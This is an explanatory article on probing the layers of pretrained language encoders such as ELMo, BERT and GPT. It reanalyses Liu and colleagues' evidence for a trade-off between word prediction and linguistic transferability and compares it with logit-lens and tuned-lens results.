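# General and task-specific features across the layers of pretrained language encoders

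## Layers, probes and the two meanings of "task-specific"

A pretrained language encoder is a neural network that turns a sequence of words into a sequence of vectors, one per word. Each vector is a list of several hundred numbers or more and depends on the surrounding words. In the first stage, called pretraining, developers train the network to guess words in a large body of plain text, which requires no human labels. They then reuse the vectors for other purposes, such as tagging parts of speech or answering questions. Three well-known early examples from 2018 are OpenAI's GPT, Google's BERT, and ELMo, from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington.

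An encoder is a stack of layers, each of which produces its own vector for every word. Anyone who reuses the vectors has to choose a layer, and the layers are not equally good. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, reported that the layers best at the pretraining exercise score worse on tests of linguistic knowledge. They proposed that because a vector has a fixed size, carrying more information specific to pretraining leaves less room for information of general use.

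### One vector per word per layer

A pretrained encoder first gives each word in a sentence a vector that ignores the surrounding words. These vectors form layer 0. In "Janet will back the bill", an example from the textbook chapter *RNNs and LSTMs* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the layer-0 vector for "bill" does not distinguish a proposed law from a duck's beak. ELMo computes layer 0 from each word's letters, while BERT looks up words and word fragments in a list of 30,000 and adds a vector for position. Layer 1 uses the sentence's layer-0 vectors to produce a new vector for each word that includes information from its context. Layer 2 does the same with layer 1's output, and so on. Layers 1 and above are contextual layers, and the last of them, the top layer, feeds the pretraining prediction.

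ELMo has two contextual layers, so it yields three vectors per word. The smaller BERT has twelve contextual layers with 768 numbers in each vector, and the larger one has twenty-four with 1,024. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced ELMo, illustrates what context adds with the word "play". GloVe, an older method that assigns each word a single vector for all its uses, places "play" near "playing", "game" and "football". ELMo's contextual vector for "play" in a sentence about a baseball fielder is close to its vector for another sporting "play", and its vector for a Broadway "play" is close to that for another theatrical one.

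The encoders differ in how context travels from word to word. ELMo uses LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which are a kind of recurrent network. A recurrent layer processes one word at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, forward along the sentence. In its simplest form the update is

$$h_t = g(U h_{t-1} + W x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the input for word $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the state after the previous word, $U$ and $W$ are learned matrices and $g$ is a non-linear function. The same $h_t$ serves as the layer's vector for word $t$ and as its memory for everything that came before. An LSTM adds gates, which Mueller (2026), in *Neural Sequence Modeling*, defines as learned mechanisms for filtering or transmitting information. At each word, as Smith (2026), in *Natural Language Processing*, lays out the steps, the LSTM discards some of the past context, extracts information from the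 state and the current input, and selects what to add. For "Janet" to affect the vector of "bill", the information has to survive four such updates.

The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation, has no running state. Each layer multiplies every word's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update "bill", the layer takes the dot product of the query of "bill" with the key of every word in the sentence, rescales these scores, converts them into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values with those weights. For all words at once:

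$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key. Each layer runs several of these operations in parallel (eight in the original design), and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Information from "Janet" reaches "bill" in a single step, and would do so even if a hundred words separated them. If the network must work strictly from left to right, it sets the scores of later words to minus infinity, which gives them zero weight.

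Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, point out that a recurrent network must compress the whole history into its state vector before it makes a prediction, while a transformer can refer directly to earlier words. This architectural difference is a reason not to assume that a finding about one kind of encoder applies to the other. However, ELMo, which is recurrent, and the transformer both use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. An upper layer therefore starts from what the layer below held, so general features can persist upward unless training leads the network to overwrite them.

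### Three pretraining objectives

Ordinary language modelling, the objective GPT uses, predicts each word from the words to its left. Given "my dog is", for example, the model might have to predict "hairy". The top-layer vector at the position of "is" therefore has to support a guess about a different word, "hairy".

ELMo uses a bidirectional language model, or biLM, which is really two language models side by side. For the word "is", the forward model predicts it from "my dog" and the backward model from "hairy". Training maximises the sum of the two log-likelihoods over a text of $N$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_N$:

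$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big(\log p(t_k \mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}) + \log p(t_k \mid t_{k+1},\dots,t_N)\Big)$$

ELMo's forward and backward directions share layer 0 and the final word classifier, but each has its own LSTMs. Each contextual vector consists of 512 numbers from the forward LSTMs followed by 512 from the backward LSTMs, and the two halves never mix inside the encoder.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, explain that if every layer of a multi-layer network used the context on both sides, each word would indirectly "see itself", so predicting it would be trivial. They avoid this with masked language modelling, which picks 15% of the tokens at random for prediction. If it picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", the encoder receives a mask symbol in that position 80% of the time, a random word such as "apple" 10% of the time, and "hairy" itself the other 10%. The target is "hairy"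 in every case. Because the encoder can't tell which unmasked words it will have to predict, it needs a usable vector at every position. BERT is also pretrained to decide whether one passage of text really followed another.

Information "specific to the pretraining task" differs between encoders. In GPT it concerns the next word, and in ELMo it concerns both the next word and the previous one. In BERT it concerns the word that belongs at the vector's own position, which is much closer to what a part-of-speech tagger needs.

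### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives to each correct word, so lower is better. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates it with a language of three words, red, blue and green, and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each assigns the text a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.1 = 0.04096. Its average negative log probability per word is about 0.639, so its perplexity is about 1.89.

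Perplexity thus behaves like a count of the words a model is choosing among. *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0*, a set of teaching notes, shows that a model that is always certain and always right scores 1, and one that guesses evenly among $V$ words scores $V$. ELMo's perplexity, averaged over its two directions, was 39.7, roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among forty words. Jurafsky and Martin add that two perplexities are comparable only if the models have identical vocabularies. Comparing the layers of one encoder meets that condition, but comparing ELMo with BERT does not, because BERT's vocabulary is made up of word fragments.

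### Linear probes and the scalar mix

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on an encoder's vectors to test whether some property can be predicted from them. Part-of-speech tagging is a good example because a word's part of speech can depend on context. For instance, "back" is a verb in "Janet will back the bill" and a noun in "my back hurts".

1. Run a set of sentences with known tags through the encoder, with its weights frozen, and record the chosen layer's vector $h$ for each word.
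2. Multiply $h$ by a matrix $A$, add a vector $b$, and convert the result into a probability for each tag: $p = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$.
3. Adjust $A$ and $b$, and nothing else, until the correct tags get high probability.
4. Measure accuracy on sentences that played no part in the training. This is the probing score.

Repeating this for every layer gives a layer profile, the curve of the score against layer number. For ELMo, Peters and colleagues obtained 97.3% at layer 1 and 96.8% at layer 2 on text from the *Wall Street Journal*. The gap is small, but so is the range in which the layers can differ, since Liu and colleagues got 90.5% from a linear probe on GloVe vectors, which contain no context.

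The probe is linear because a larger classifier could work out the tags by itself from weak clues. Liu and colleagues say that a linear probe keeps the focus on what it can *easily* extract. Researchers disagree about how much they can infer from a probing score about how the encoder itself works.

The pretraining task can also serve as a probing task. For a language-modelling probe, researchers freeze the encoder, train a new classifier to predict words from a single layer's vectors, and record its perplexity. Repeating this for each layer gives every layer a score on word prediction, a task for which only the top layer's vectors were used directly during pretraining.

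A user does not have to settle on one layer. The ELMo paper introduced a learned weighted average, now usually called a scalar mix:

$$\gamma \sum_{j=0}^{L} s_j h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is a word's vector at layer $j$, and $L$ is the number of contextual layers. The weights $s_j$ are positive and sum to one, and $\gamma$ is a single number that scales the result. Training on the user's task sets the weights and $\gamma$, while the encoder stays frozen. With ELMo's three layers, weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 would give a vector half of which comes from layer 1. When Peters and colleagues used the top layer alone without the scale factor, training failed completely on one task and ended well below the baseline on another. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, their system scored 80.8 without ELMo, 84.7 with the top layer only, 85.0 with a plain average of the layers and 85.2 with learned weights.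 The top layer alone supplied most of the gain there, which is a reason not to dismiss it as too specialised.

### What the claim says

The idea that networks run from general to specific came from image recognition. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, split the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first $n$ layers of one network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the other half. Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly, but performance fell as they copied more. Some of this drop also appeared when the new upper layers were trained on the same half as the copied layers, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other in ways that retraining could not recover. This co-adaptation caused most of the drop in layers 3 to 5,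 while specificity caused most of it in layers 6 and 7.

For language encoders, the claim combines an observation with an explanation. Within one encoder, layers with lower perplexity under a language-modelling probe tend to have lower probing scores on linguistic tasks. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that pretraining rewards only what helps the pretraining task, that transferable features arise incidentally, and that the two kinds of information compete for space in a vector of fixed size. The observation does not establish this explanation, since a top layer might drop general features because pretraining does not reward keeping them there, even if the vector has room to spare. Wider vectors should ease the conflict only if room is the constraint.

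The claim also doesn't imply that better language models make worse encoders. In the same study, pretraining on more text gave more transferable vectors. A feature can also be both general and task-specific. Knowing that the next word is probably a noun helps to predict it and is also grammatical knowledge, so the competition can only be over information that serves one side and not the other.

In this literature, "task-specific" can mean specific to the pretraining task or to the task a user later cares about. The ELMo paper calls the scalar mix "task specific" in the second sense. Liu and colleagues use both senses in one sentence, saying that the upper LSTM layers are "more pretraining task-specific" and so probably need more fine-tuning (further training of the encoder on the user's data) to become "appropriately task specific". The trade-off involves only the first sense. For a user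 whose task is to predict the next word, the two senses coincide and the top layer is the natural choice.

Whether a layer counts as "general" also depends on how generality is measured, and the claim relies on a set of linguistic probes. Liu and colleagues measure a layer's transferability by how well probes trained on its frozen vectors perform on seventeen English tasks. The probes label single words, mark out spans such as names, or classify pairs of words, for instance by whether two expressions refer to the same person. About half of the tasks test syntax. None involves classifying the sentiment of a sentence or answering a question, although the ELMo paper had used both to show that its vectors were useful. A different set of tasks could rank the layers differently. Yosinski and colleagues had already defined features learned on one task as general only to the extent that they work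 for a particular second task, and they found that transfer got worse as the two tasks grew less alike.

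## The experiment behind the claim: testing each ELMo layer on language modelling

After scoring every layer on probing tasks, Liu and colleagues asked why the layers differ. In the LSTM versions of ELMo, the first contextual layer scored best on most tasks. In the transformers, the best layer varied by task but was usually near the middle. Liu and colleagues attributed these differences to competition for space in a fixed-size vector, which they called "an inherent trade-off".

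Under this hypothesis, if a vector is full, adding information that only word prediction needs must push other information out, so the layers that hold the most information about word prediction should do worst on the linguistic probes. Liu and colleagues tested this with a language-modelling probe on each layer.

### A new word classifier for every layer

Liu and colleagues used three versions of ELMo: the original with two LSTM layers, one with four LSTM layers, and one with six transformer layers instead of LSTMs. All three were pretrained on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a newswire collection with about 800 million tokens and, according to Peters and colleagues, approximately 30 million sentences. The sentences are in random order, so none of the encoders could learn from context beyond a single sentence. Liu and colleagues left out BERT and OpenAI's GPT because the code for pretraining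 them was not public.

For each layer $j$, the new next-word classifier has the same linear form as the other probes:

$$p_j(t_{k+1}=w) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_j\,\overrightarrow{h}_{k,j} + b_j\big)_w$$

Here $\overrightarrow{h}_{k,j}$ is the forward half of the vector for word $k$, and the matrix $W_j$ has one row for every word in the vocabulary. The next-word classifier cannot use the backward half, because the backward network has already processed the next word. A matching classifier predicts the previous word from the backward half. The layer's score is the average of the two perplexities.

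Liu and colleagues used the part of the benchmark held out from the encoders' pretraining. They trained the classifiers on 80% of it, 6.2 million tokens, and measured perplexity on the remaining 1.6 million. Using data from the same benchmark as pretraining kept a change of domain from distorting the results.

At layer 0 the classifier predicts the next word from the current word alone. For "the" in "Janet will back the bill", its input contains no information about "Janet" or "back". From layer 1 upward the vector can carry information about earlier words, so perplexity should drop sharply between layers 0 and 1 in any working language model. The hypothesis is about what happens above layer 1.

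### The perplexities

A reposted copy of the authors' slides lists these values for the two LSTM encoders:

| Encoder | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-layer LSTM | 7026 | 920 | 235 | | |
| 4-layer LSTM | 4204 | 2398 | 2363 | 1013 | 195 |

In the LSTM models, perplexity falls with each higher layer, though it barely changes between layers 1 and 2 of the 4-layer model, which Liu and colleagues thought deserved further study. The transformer's top layer has a perplexity of 91 in the slides, the lowest value of all, but perplexity does not fall steadily across the layers below it. Liu and colleagues had expected the top layer to have the lowest perplexity in every model, because its output went to the word classifier during pretraining.

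These perplexities are very high for a language model. ELMo's own perplexity was 39.7, yet a new classifier on the same top-layer vectors reached only 235. Most of the gap probably comes from the classifier, which learned from less than 1% as much text as the original one. Its training text contained only about six examples of a word that occurs once in a million tokens. The perplexities therefore measure how easily a classifier can learn from little data to predict words from a layer, rather than everything the layer contains about the next word. Linear probes for grammar have the same limitation, so the two kinds of score are loosely comparable.

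The values are also imprecise at the high end. Layer 0 has the same design in all three encoders, yet its perplexity is 7026 in one LSTM model and 4204 in the other. Some of that difference may be real, because layer 0 is trained together with the layers above it, but small gaps are still weak evidence of a difference between layers.

Liu and colleagues concluded from the perplexities and probing scores that in all three models the layers "better-suited for language modeling" also have worse probing scores. They compared the two patterns by eye and gave no correlation coefficient, but their appendix lists every probing score for every layer, so readers can check the match task by task.

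### The 4-layer LSTM as a worked example

The 4-layer LSTM is the best example because it has more layers than the original ELMo and a steadier perplexity curve than the transformer. The appendix gives 21 scores per layer, since some tasks have several versions or use two corpora. The table shows nine of them, with the mean of all 21 in the last row. That mean is only a rough summary because it mixes accuracies with other kinds of score.

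| 4-layer LSTM | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 4204 | 2398 | 2363 | 1013 | 195 |
| CCG supertags | 73.41 | 93.81 | 92.47 | 91.56 | 90.67 |
| Part of speech (newspaper text) | 93.42 | 97.31 | 97.09 | 96.82 | 96.44 |
| Grandparent label | 55.40 | 81.57 | 77.08 | 75.58 | 75.70 |
| Semantic tags | 83.95 | 94.18 | 93.43 | 92.82 | 91.90 |
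| Conjuncts | 15.15 | 36.37 | 31.44 | 28.57 | 26.31 |
| Named entities | 63.96 | 81.04 | 80.19 | 81.56 | 82.06 |
| Is there a grammatical link? (newspaper text) | 78.09 | 88.79 | 87.33 | 86.74 | 87.61 |
| Which kind of link? (newspaper text) | 82.13 | 96.20 | 95.38 | 95.06 | 94.14 |
| Coreference | 73.57 | 72.93 | 71.78 | 70.11 | 68.36 |
| Mean of all 21 scores | 65.1 | 81.6 | 79.9 | 79.2 | 78.7 |

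CCG supertagging fits the claim best. A CCG supertag is a detailed label that specifies what a word combines with. In "Janet will back the bill", the supertag of "back" shows that the verb needs an object to its right and a subject to its left. Accuracy falls at every step from layer 1 to layer 4, from 93.81% to 90.67%, as perplexity improves from 2398 to 195. The probe therefore mislabels about 50% more words at layer 4 than at layer 1.

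Most of the other tasks follow the same pattern. From layer 1 to layer 4, 20 of the 21 scores fall, and 11 of them fall at every step. In the 2-layer LSTM, 20 of the 21 scores fall from layer 1 to layer 2, while perplexity improves from 920 to 235. The only score that rises there, from 74.12 to 75.44, is for naming the role of a preposition, such as time or place. The scores on that task are all consistent with a test set of 456 prepositions, so the rise amounts to six more correct answers.

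The top layer is specialised for word prediction, but its losses are modest compared with what context adds. The 4-layer LSTM's mean score rises 16.5 points from layer 0, whose vectors are context-free, to layer 1, then falls 2.9 points by the top layer. On CCG supertagging, the top layer keeps 17 of the 20 points gained at layer 1.

### Where the scores and the hypothesis part

The 4-layer LSTM's top layer scores higher than layer 1 only on named entities, at 82.06 against 81.04. The gain is small but probably not noise. Layer 0 has the same design in all three encoders, so its scores give a rough idea of how much results vary between separately trained networks. On named entities, those scores lie within 0.43 points of one another. On grammatical error detection they range from 8.46 to 18.49, so differences of a few points on that task mean little. The gain on named entities fits the idea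 of a trade-off if knowing that a word is part of a company's name helps to predict the word beside it, since such a feature would be both general and specific to pretraining.

The sizes of the changes are harder to explain. Perplexity is an exponential, so its logarithm is a fairer measure of improvement. The log perplexity of the 4-layer LSTM falls by 0.01 from layer 1 to 2, by 0.85 from layer 2 to 3 and by 1.65 from layer 3 to 4. Over the same steps, the mean probing score falls by 1.6, 0.8 and 0.5 points. So the more word prediction improves from one layer to the next, the less linguistic information is lost.

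Grandparent labels show this clearly. In "Janet will back the bill", the word "bill" belongs to the noun phrase "the bill", which belongs to the verb phrase "back the bill", and the probe must name the larger phrase's type. Accuracy drops from 81.57% to 77.08% between layers 1 and 2, and by less than 1.5 points over the next two layers. The comparison depends on the perplexity of layer 2. If the true value were lower by a factor of about 1.7, the ratio between the two layer-0 values, the step from layer 1 to layer 2 would no longer be the smallest improvement in word prediction.

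In the final step, from layer 3 to layer 4, perplexity falls more than fivefold, yet 8 of the 21 scores rise. The probe for whether two words are grammatically linked improves from 86.74 to 87.61 on newspaper text and from 84.17 to 85.09 on web text. The equivalent probe for links of meaning improves from 84.44 to 85.81. The score for event factuality, which is whether an event mentioned in a sentence really happened, rises from 70.66 to 72.59.

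The fixed-size hypothesis could still be right if layer 2 holds more information for word prediction in a form that layers 3 and 4 can use but a linear classifier cannot. This is quite possible, since the top layer computes its prediction from the lower layers' output. But perplexity would then not measure how task-specific a layer is, so the experiment could not confirm the hypothesis either. A simpler explanation is that layers 1 and 2 differ for some reason unrelated to how much information the vector can hold.

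Comparing the two LSTM encoders gives another reason for doubt. Their first layers have nearly identical mean probing scores, 81.7 in the 2-layer model and 81.6 in the 4-layer one, but the 2-layer model's first layer predicts words much better, with a perplexity of 920 compared with 2398. This comparison is weaker than one between layers of the same network because the two models were trained separately. Still, it suggests that the 4-layer model's first layer could predict words better without losing linguistic information.

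### Layer 0 and the meaning of "general"

Layer 0 sets a firmer limit on the claimed trade-off between word prediction and probing scores. It has the highest perplexity in both LSTM encoders and also the lowest score on 20 of the 21 measures. Word prediction and probing scores both improve greatly from layer 0 to layer 1 because both benefit from context, so the trade-off can only hold among contextual layers.

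Coreference is the exception. The probe predicts whether two mentions refer to the same person or thing, and random guessing would get half of the pairs right. In the 4-layer LSTM, layer 0 scores highest, at 73.57, and layer 4 scores 68.36. GloVe's context-free vectors score 72.96, well above layer 4. Context evidently adds nothing the probe can use here, so the probe may rely mostly on the words themselves, for instance by matching a name with the same name later in the sentence.

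This drop is good evidence that the upper layers lose information, and the identity of the current word is a likely candidate. The forward network can predict the next word without an exact record of the word it has just read, as long as it keeps what that word implies about the next one. But the drop fits two explanations equally well. The vector may have lacked room for the word's identity alongside other information, or training may not have rewarded keeping it.

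Peters and colleagues had explained ELMo's layers differently, proposing that the lower layer models syntax and the higher one models the meaning of words in context. That would explain why named entities improve with depth while CCG supertags get worse. It does not explain the results for semantic tags, which label each word by its contribution to meaning and fall from 94.18 to 91.90 in the 4-layer LSTM, or for the classification of semantic links, which falls from 93.27 to 89.45. Liu and colleagues doubted that upper layers encode meaning for its own sake. They thought it more likely that some kinds of meaning happen to help with word prediction and so appear in the layers that specialise in it. Their account fits the mixed results on semantic tasks better, although it does not predict which tasks will improve with depth.

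### The transformer version

In the transformer, probing scores first rise with depth and then fall:

| 6-layer ELMo transformer | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCG supertags | 91.66 | 92.68 | 92.82 | 91.86 | 91.06 | 90.19 |
| Grandparent label | 77.28 | 81.37 | 82.16 | 81.48 | 79.65 | 77.40 |
| Named entities | 78.51 | 80.92 | 80.80 | 80.47 | 81.21 | 79.77 |
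| Conjuncts | 26.56 | 34.99 | 38.23 | 38.52 | 35.49 | 29.17 |
| Coreference | 72.47 | 73.03 | 72.62 | 71.80 | 71.62 | 66.35 |
| Mean of all 21 scores | 78.6 | 80.4 | 80.6 | 80.4 | 79.4 | 77.9 |

The top layer fits the claim. It has the lowest perplexity, but it is the best layer on none of the 21 measures and the worst contextual layer on 11. The score for conjuncts drops most between the layer below and the top layer, from 35.49 to 29.17, followed by the score for coreference, from 71.62 to 66.35. The drop in coreference again suggests that the layer next to the output discards the identity of the current word.

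Among the lower layers, however, layer 3 beats layer 1 on 15 of the 21 measures, with leads of almost 5 points on grandparent labels and more than 11 on conjuncts (the words or phrases that "and" or "or" joins). For the trade-off to explain this, layer 1 would have to hold more information specific to word prediction than layer 3. A simpler explanation is that a single attention layer captures too little of the sentence's structure, and layers 2 and 3 add more. An LSTM processes all the preceding words in a sentence within its first layer, which may be why its scores peak there.

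### What the comparison controls

The three encoders have the same training text, objective and layer 0 design, and Liu and colleagues applied the same kind of classifier to every layer.

Depth is the main variable the experiment does not control for. In both LSTMs, perplexity falls with each successive layer, so any property that changes steadily with depth would correlate with perplexity just as well, even if it had nothing to do with word prediction. Only the transformer could separate depth from perplexity, because its perplexities do not follow layer order, but the claim explains its lower layers least well.

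The three encoders also have only twelve contextual layers in total. The original ELMo has two, which can come in only two orders, so it had an even chance of fitting the claim by luck. The deeper LSTM has four layers and 24 possible orders, so its match between perplexity and mean score is less likely to be luck, but a simple effect of depth would produce the same match. The LSTMs have two or four layers and the transformer has six, so comparing the architectures also partly compares shallow networks with deep ones.

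All three encoders were trained on the same collection of English news sentences. Each linguistic probe uses both the forward and backward halves of a layer's vector, while each word classifier uses only one half, so a layer whose halves complement each other well would improve the probe scores but not perplexity.

Finally, the evidence is correlational. Liu and colleagues measured existing encoders and never varied the width of the vectors, which their explanation depends on. The experiment supports the narrower claim that ELMo's top layers are best at word prediction and lose some linguistic information that is easy to read from lower layers.

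### Logit lens and tuned lens

Later researchers have read word predictions from the middle layers of much larger transformers, mainly to find out how a model arrives at its output. In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist described a shortcut called the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*, a post about OpenAI's GPT-2. Where Liu and colleagues trained a new classifier for each layer, the logit lens takes the model's own output classifier and applies it to a layer for which it was never meant:

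$$p_j = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_j)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the top layer's vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and LN is the rescaling step the model normally applies just before it. The method requires no training. It can work because residual connections carry information upward, so a middle layer's vector may already point towards the words the model eventually scores highly. Nostalgebraist found that the resulting predictions made intuitive sense in GPT-2, and in 2021 extended the work to other models with between 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

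The shortcut assumes that all layers represent information in the same way. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that this assumption often fails. Features may take a different form from one layer to the next, which the paper calls representational drift, and the logit lens gives implausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In the 32-layer, 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, it produces nothing interpretable before layer 21. A researcher relying on it might conclude that the first twenty layers contain almost no information about the next word, when in fact the output classifier cannot decode it. Liu and colleagues' experiment avoids this error because each classifier could adapt to its own layer.

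The tuned lens is a compromise between the two methods. It keeps the model's output classifier but first passes the vector through a small learned correction for each layer:

$$p_j = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_j h_j + b_j)\big)$$

Only $A_j$ and $b_j$ need training. For vectors of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 30,000 words, this correction has about 590,000 weights, whereas a new word classifier would have about 23 million. Fewer weights need less text to train, which matters given how poorly the retrained ELMo classifiers did with 6.2 million tokens. The tuned lens is also trained to match the probabilities that the model gives at its top layer, rather than to predict the actual next word as the ELMo classifiers were. It therefore measures how close a layer's prediction is to the model's final prediction, although researchers can still score its predictions against real text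 by perplexity.

The tuned lens also partly addresses a worry about all probes, that a classifier may use information that the network itself ignores. In experiments that altered the vectors, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* found that the features that most influence the lens's output also influence the model's own output. Liu and colleagues did not run this kind of check on their word classifiers.

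### Prediction and depth in newer transformers

With the tuned lens, word prediction improves steadily with depth in left-to-right transformers of up to 20 billion parameters. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that each successive layer reaches a lower perplexity and that the predictions converge smoothly on the final output. In this respect, the newer transformers resemble ELMo's LSTMs more than its transformer.

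The difference has several possible causes. ELMo's transformer is small, with only six layers. Its classifiers had many weights and were trained on little text, which could have made the perplexities of its middle layers erratic. The tuned lens is trained to imitate the top layer, which may make the predictions approach the top layer's more smoothly. Without a tuned lens for the ELMo transformer, or fully retrained classifiers for the newer models, it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the networks and how much to the method.

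Steady improvement in word prediction across layers casts doubt on Liu and colleagues' statement that transformer layers do not become more task-specific with depth, at least as a general rule and if perplexity is the measure. In both GPT and BERT, scores on most linguistic probes rise through the lower half of the network. If word prediction improves over those same layers, as it does in the newer models, then general and task-specific information increase together there, and any trade-off between them must begin in higher layers.

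## Layer profiles of recurrent and attention-based encoders

In ELMo's LSTMs, the mean probing score peaks at the first contextual layer, and in its transformer, at the third of six. In both architectures, the score then declines towards the top. Results from three encoders trained on one news corpus can't show whether that decline is general, or whether the position of the peak depends on the architecture, the number of layers or the pretraining objective. Probing results for other networks partly distinguish between these possibilities.

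### LSTM, transformer and gated CNN

A year before the trade-off claim appeared, Peters and colleagues, in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, studied whether architecture changes what information each layer contains. They compared the two LSTMs and the transformer that Liu and colleagues later probed, along with a gated convolutional network (gated CNN). A convolutional layer computes each word's vector from a short window of neighbouring words, so they gave the gated CNN sixteen layers to let the top one cover a wide stretch of text. They wanted the models to perform about equally well, so that differences between layers would not simply reflect one network being better than another. Perplexity was 37.5 for the 4-layer LSTM, 39.7 for the 2-layer LSTM, 40.7 for the transformer and 44.5 for the gated CNN.

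Part-of-speech accuracy peaked in the lower layers of every network, at the bottom contextual layer of the LSTM, the second layer of the transformer and the third layer of the gated CNN. The accuracies differed little, ranging from 97.2% to 97.4%, so the exact layer deserves less weight than the general position.

The second test was for constituents, the phrases into which a sentence divides, such as "the bill" or "back the bill". Peters and colleagues combined the vectors of a phrase's first and last words, trained a linear classifier to predict the phrase type, and assembled the predictions into a tree. The best layers scored close to 80 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and spurious phrases, while GloVe scored 18.1. These layers were either the same ones that did best on part of speech or higher in the network.

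The coreference test used no trained classifier. It used 904 sentences containing a pronoun and the noun phrase it refers to. The method subtracted the average vector of the phrase around the pronoun from the pronoun's own vector, to remove the dominant signal of local syntax, and then picked the most similar earlier noun that agreed in number. The best layers, which were near the top in every network, found the right noun 52% to 57% of the time, compared with 47% for always picking the first noun that agrees.

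Liu and colleagues found almost the reverse for coreference in the same 4-layer LSTM and the same transformer, with the lowest scores at the top. The two coreference tests are very different. A pronoun such as "it" reveals almost nothing by itself, so it has to be matched from context, whereas the pairs that Liu and colleagues used include repeated names. An upper layer can therefore be good at linking a pronoun to its noun and poor at recognising a repeated name. For this reason, the profile of a single task may not represent a whole linguistic level.

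Peters and colleagues also examined the scalar-mix weights learned by systems for parsing, named entities and textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). In every case, a layer below the top had the largest weight. They remarked that the most transferable vectors tend to be in the middle, "while the top layers specialize for language modeling". They had thus already published the core of the trade-off claim, and Liu and colleagues added the layer-by-layer perplexities and the idea of competition for space.

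### BERT and the OpenAI transformer

Liu and colleagues' appendix also covers three transformers from outside the ELMo family. The OpenAI transformer, the first GPT, has twelve layers, processes text only from left to right, and was trained on lowercase text from over 7,000 unpublished books. The two BERT models, with twelve and twenty-four layers, were trained on the same collection of books plus the English Wikipedia. Each cell in the table gives the best single layer's score, that layer's number in parentheses, and the top layer's score.

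| Task | OpenAI transformer (12 layers) | BERT-base (12 layers) | BERT-large (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (newspaper text) | 93.82 (4, 5) → 92.18 | 96.95 (6) → 96.09 | 96.73 (13, 14) → 92.60 |
| CCG supertags | 82.69 (12) → 82.69 | 93.67 (8) → 92.21 | 94.28 (16) → 87.65 |
| Grandparent label | 72.66 (8) → 69.14 | 81.04 (8) → 76.95 | 82.78 (16) → 71.98 |
| Conjuncts | 33.06 (8) → 25.19 | 43.93 (9) → 39.34 | 47.76 (17) → 34.38 |
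| Named entities | 58.14 (12) → 58.14 | 82.71 (9) → 80.64 | 84.44 (17) → 74.83 |
| Is there a grammatical link? (newspaper text) | 87.00 (9) → 85.06 | 88.76 (9) → 85.93 | 89.62 (17) → 83.24 |
| Event factuality | 74.03 (9) → 71.34 | 75.11 (9, 11) → 73.77 | 76.25 (19) → 72.65 |
| Coreference | 76.05 (5) → 70.44 | 76.88 (11) → 76.78 | 81.14 (21) → 79.35 |
| Mean of all 21 scores | 76.4 (8) → 74.7 | 83.1 (9) → 81.0 | 83.9 (16) → 77.3 |

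BERT-large has the steepest decline of any encoder in the study. At layer 24 the CCG probe mislabels more than twice as many words as at layer 16, and the part-of-speech probe does no better than at layer 1. Most of the decline comes after layer 20, where CCG accuracy is still 93.06%.

Comparing the two BERT models gives no support to the idea that the top layer drops linguistic information because its fixed-size vectors run out of room. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 numbers and BERT-base's have 768, so if lack of room caused the losses, BERT-large should lose less. Instead, it loses about three times as much on the mean score. This isn't a clean test, because BERT-large is also twice as deep and may have more to store.

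The OpenAI transformer is an apparent exception. Its top layer is the best single layer for CCG supertags and named entities, but only by 0.08 points over layer 7 for supertags and 0.41 for named entities. Scores also vary erratically between this encoder's layers. Part-of-speech accuracy on web text drops from 89.93% at layer 1 to 85.27% at layer 2, then rises to 89.67% at layer 3, so a lead of 0.08 is not evidence that the top layer is better.

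Even so, supertagging scores surprisingly hold up at the top layer while most other scores fall. A likely reason is that this encoder has no access to the words to the right. The supertag of "back" in "Janet will back the bill" depends on the object that follows, but the encoder's vector at that position is based only on "Janet will back". Getting the tag right therefore requires the vector to encode what is likely to follow, which is what pretraining optimizes the top layer to predict. ELMo and BERT don't need to predict the later words because ELMo's backward half and BERT's attention supply them directly. The same argument applies to names, where a word's label may depend on the rest of the name. Lowercasing removes capital letters, which makes the named-entity result harder to interpret, and the best score is only 5 points above GloVe's.

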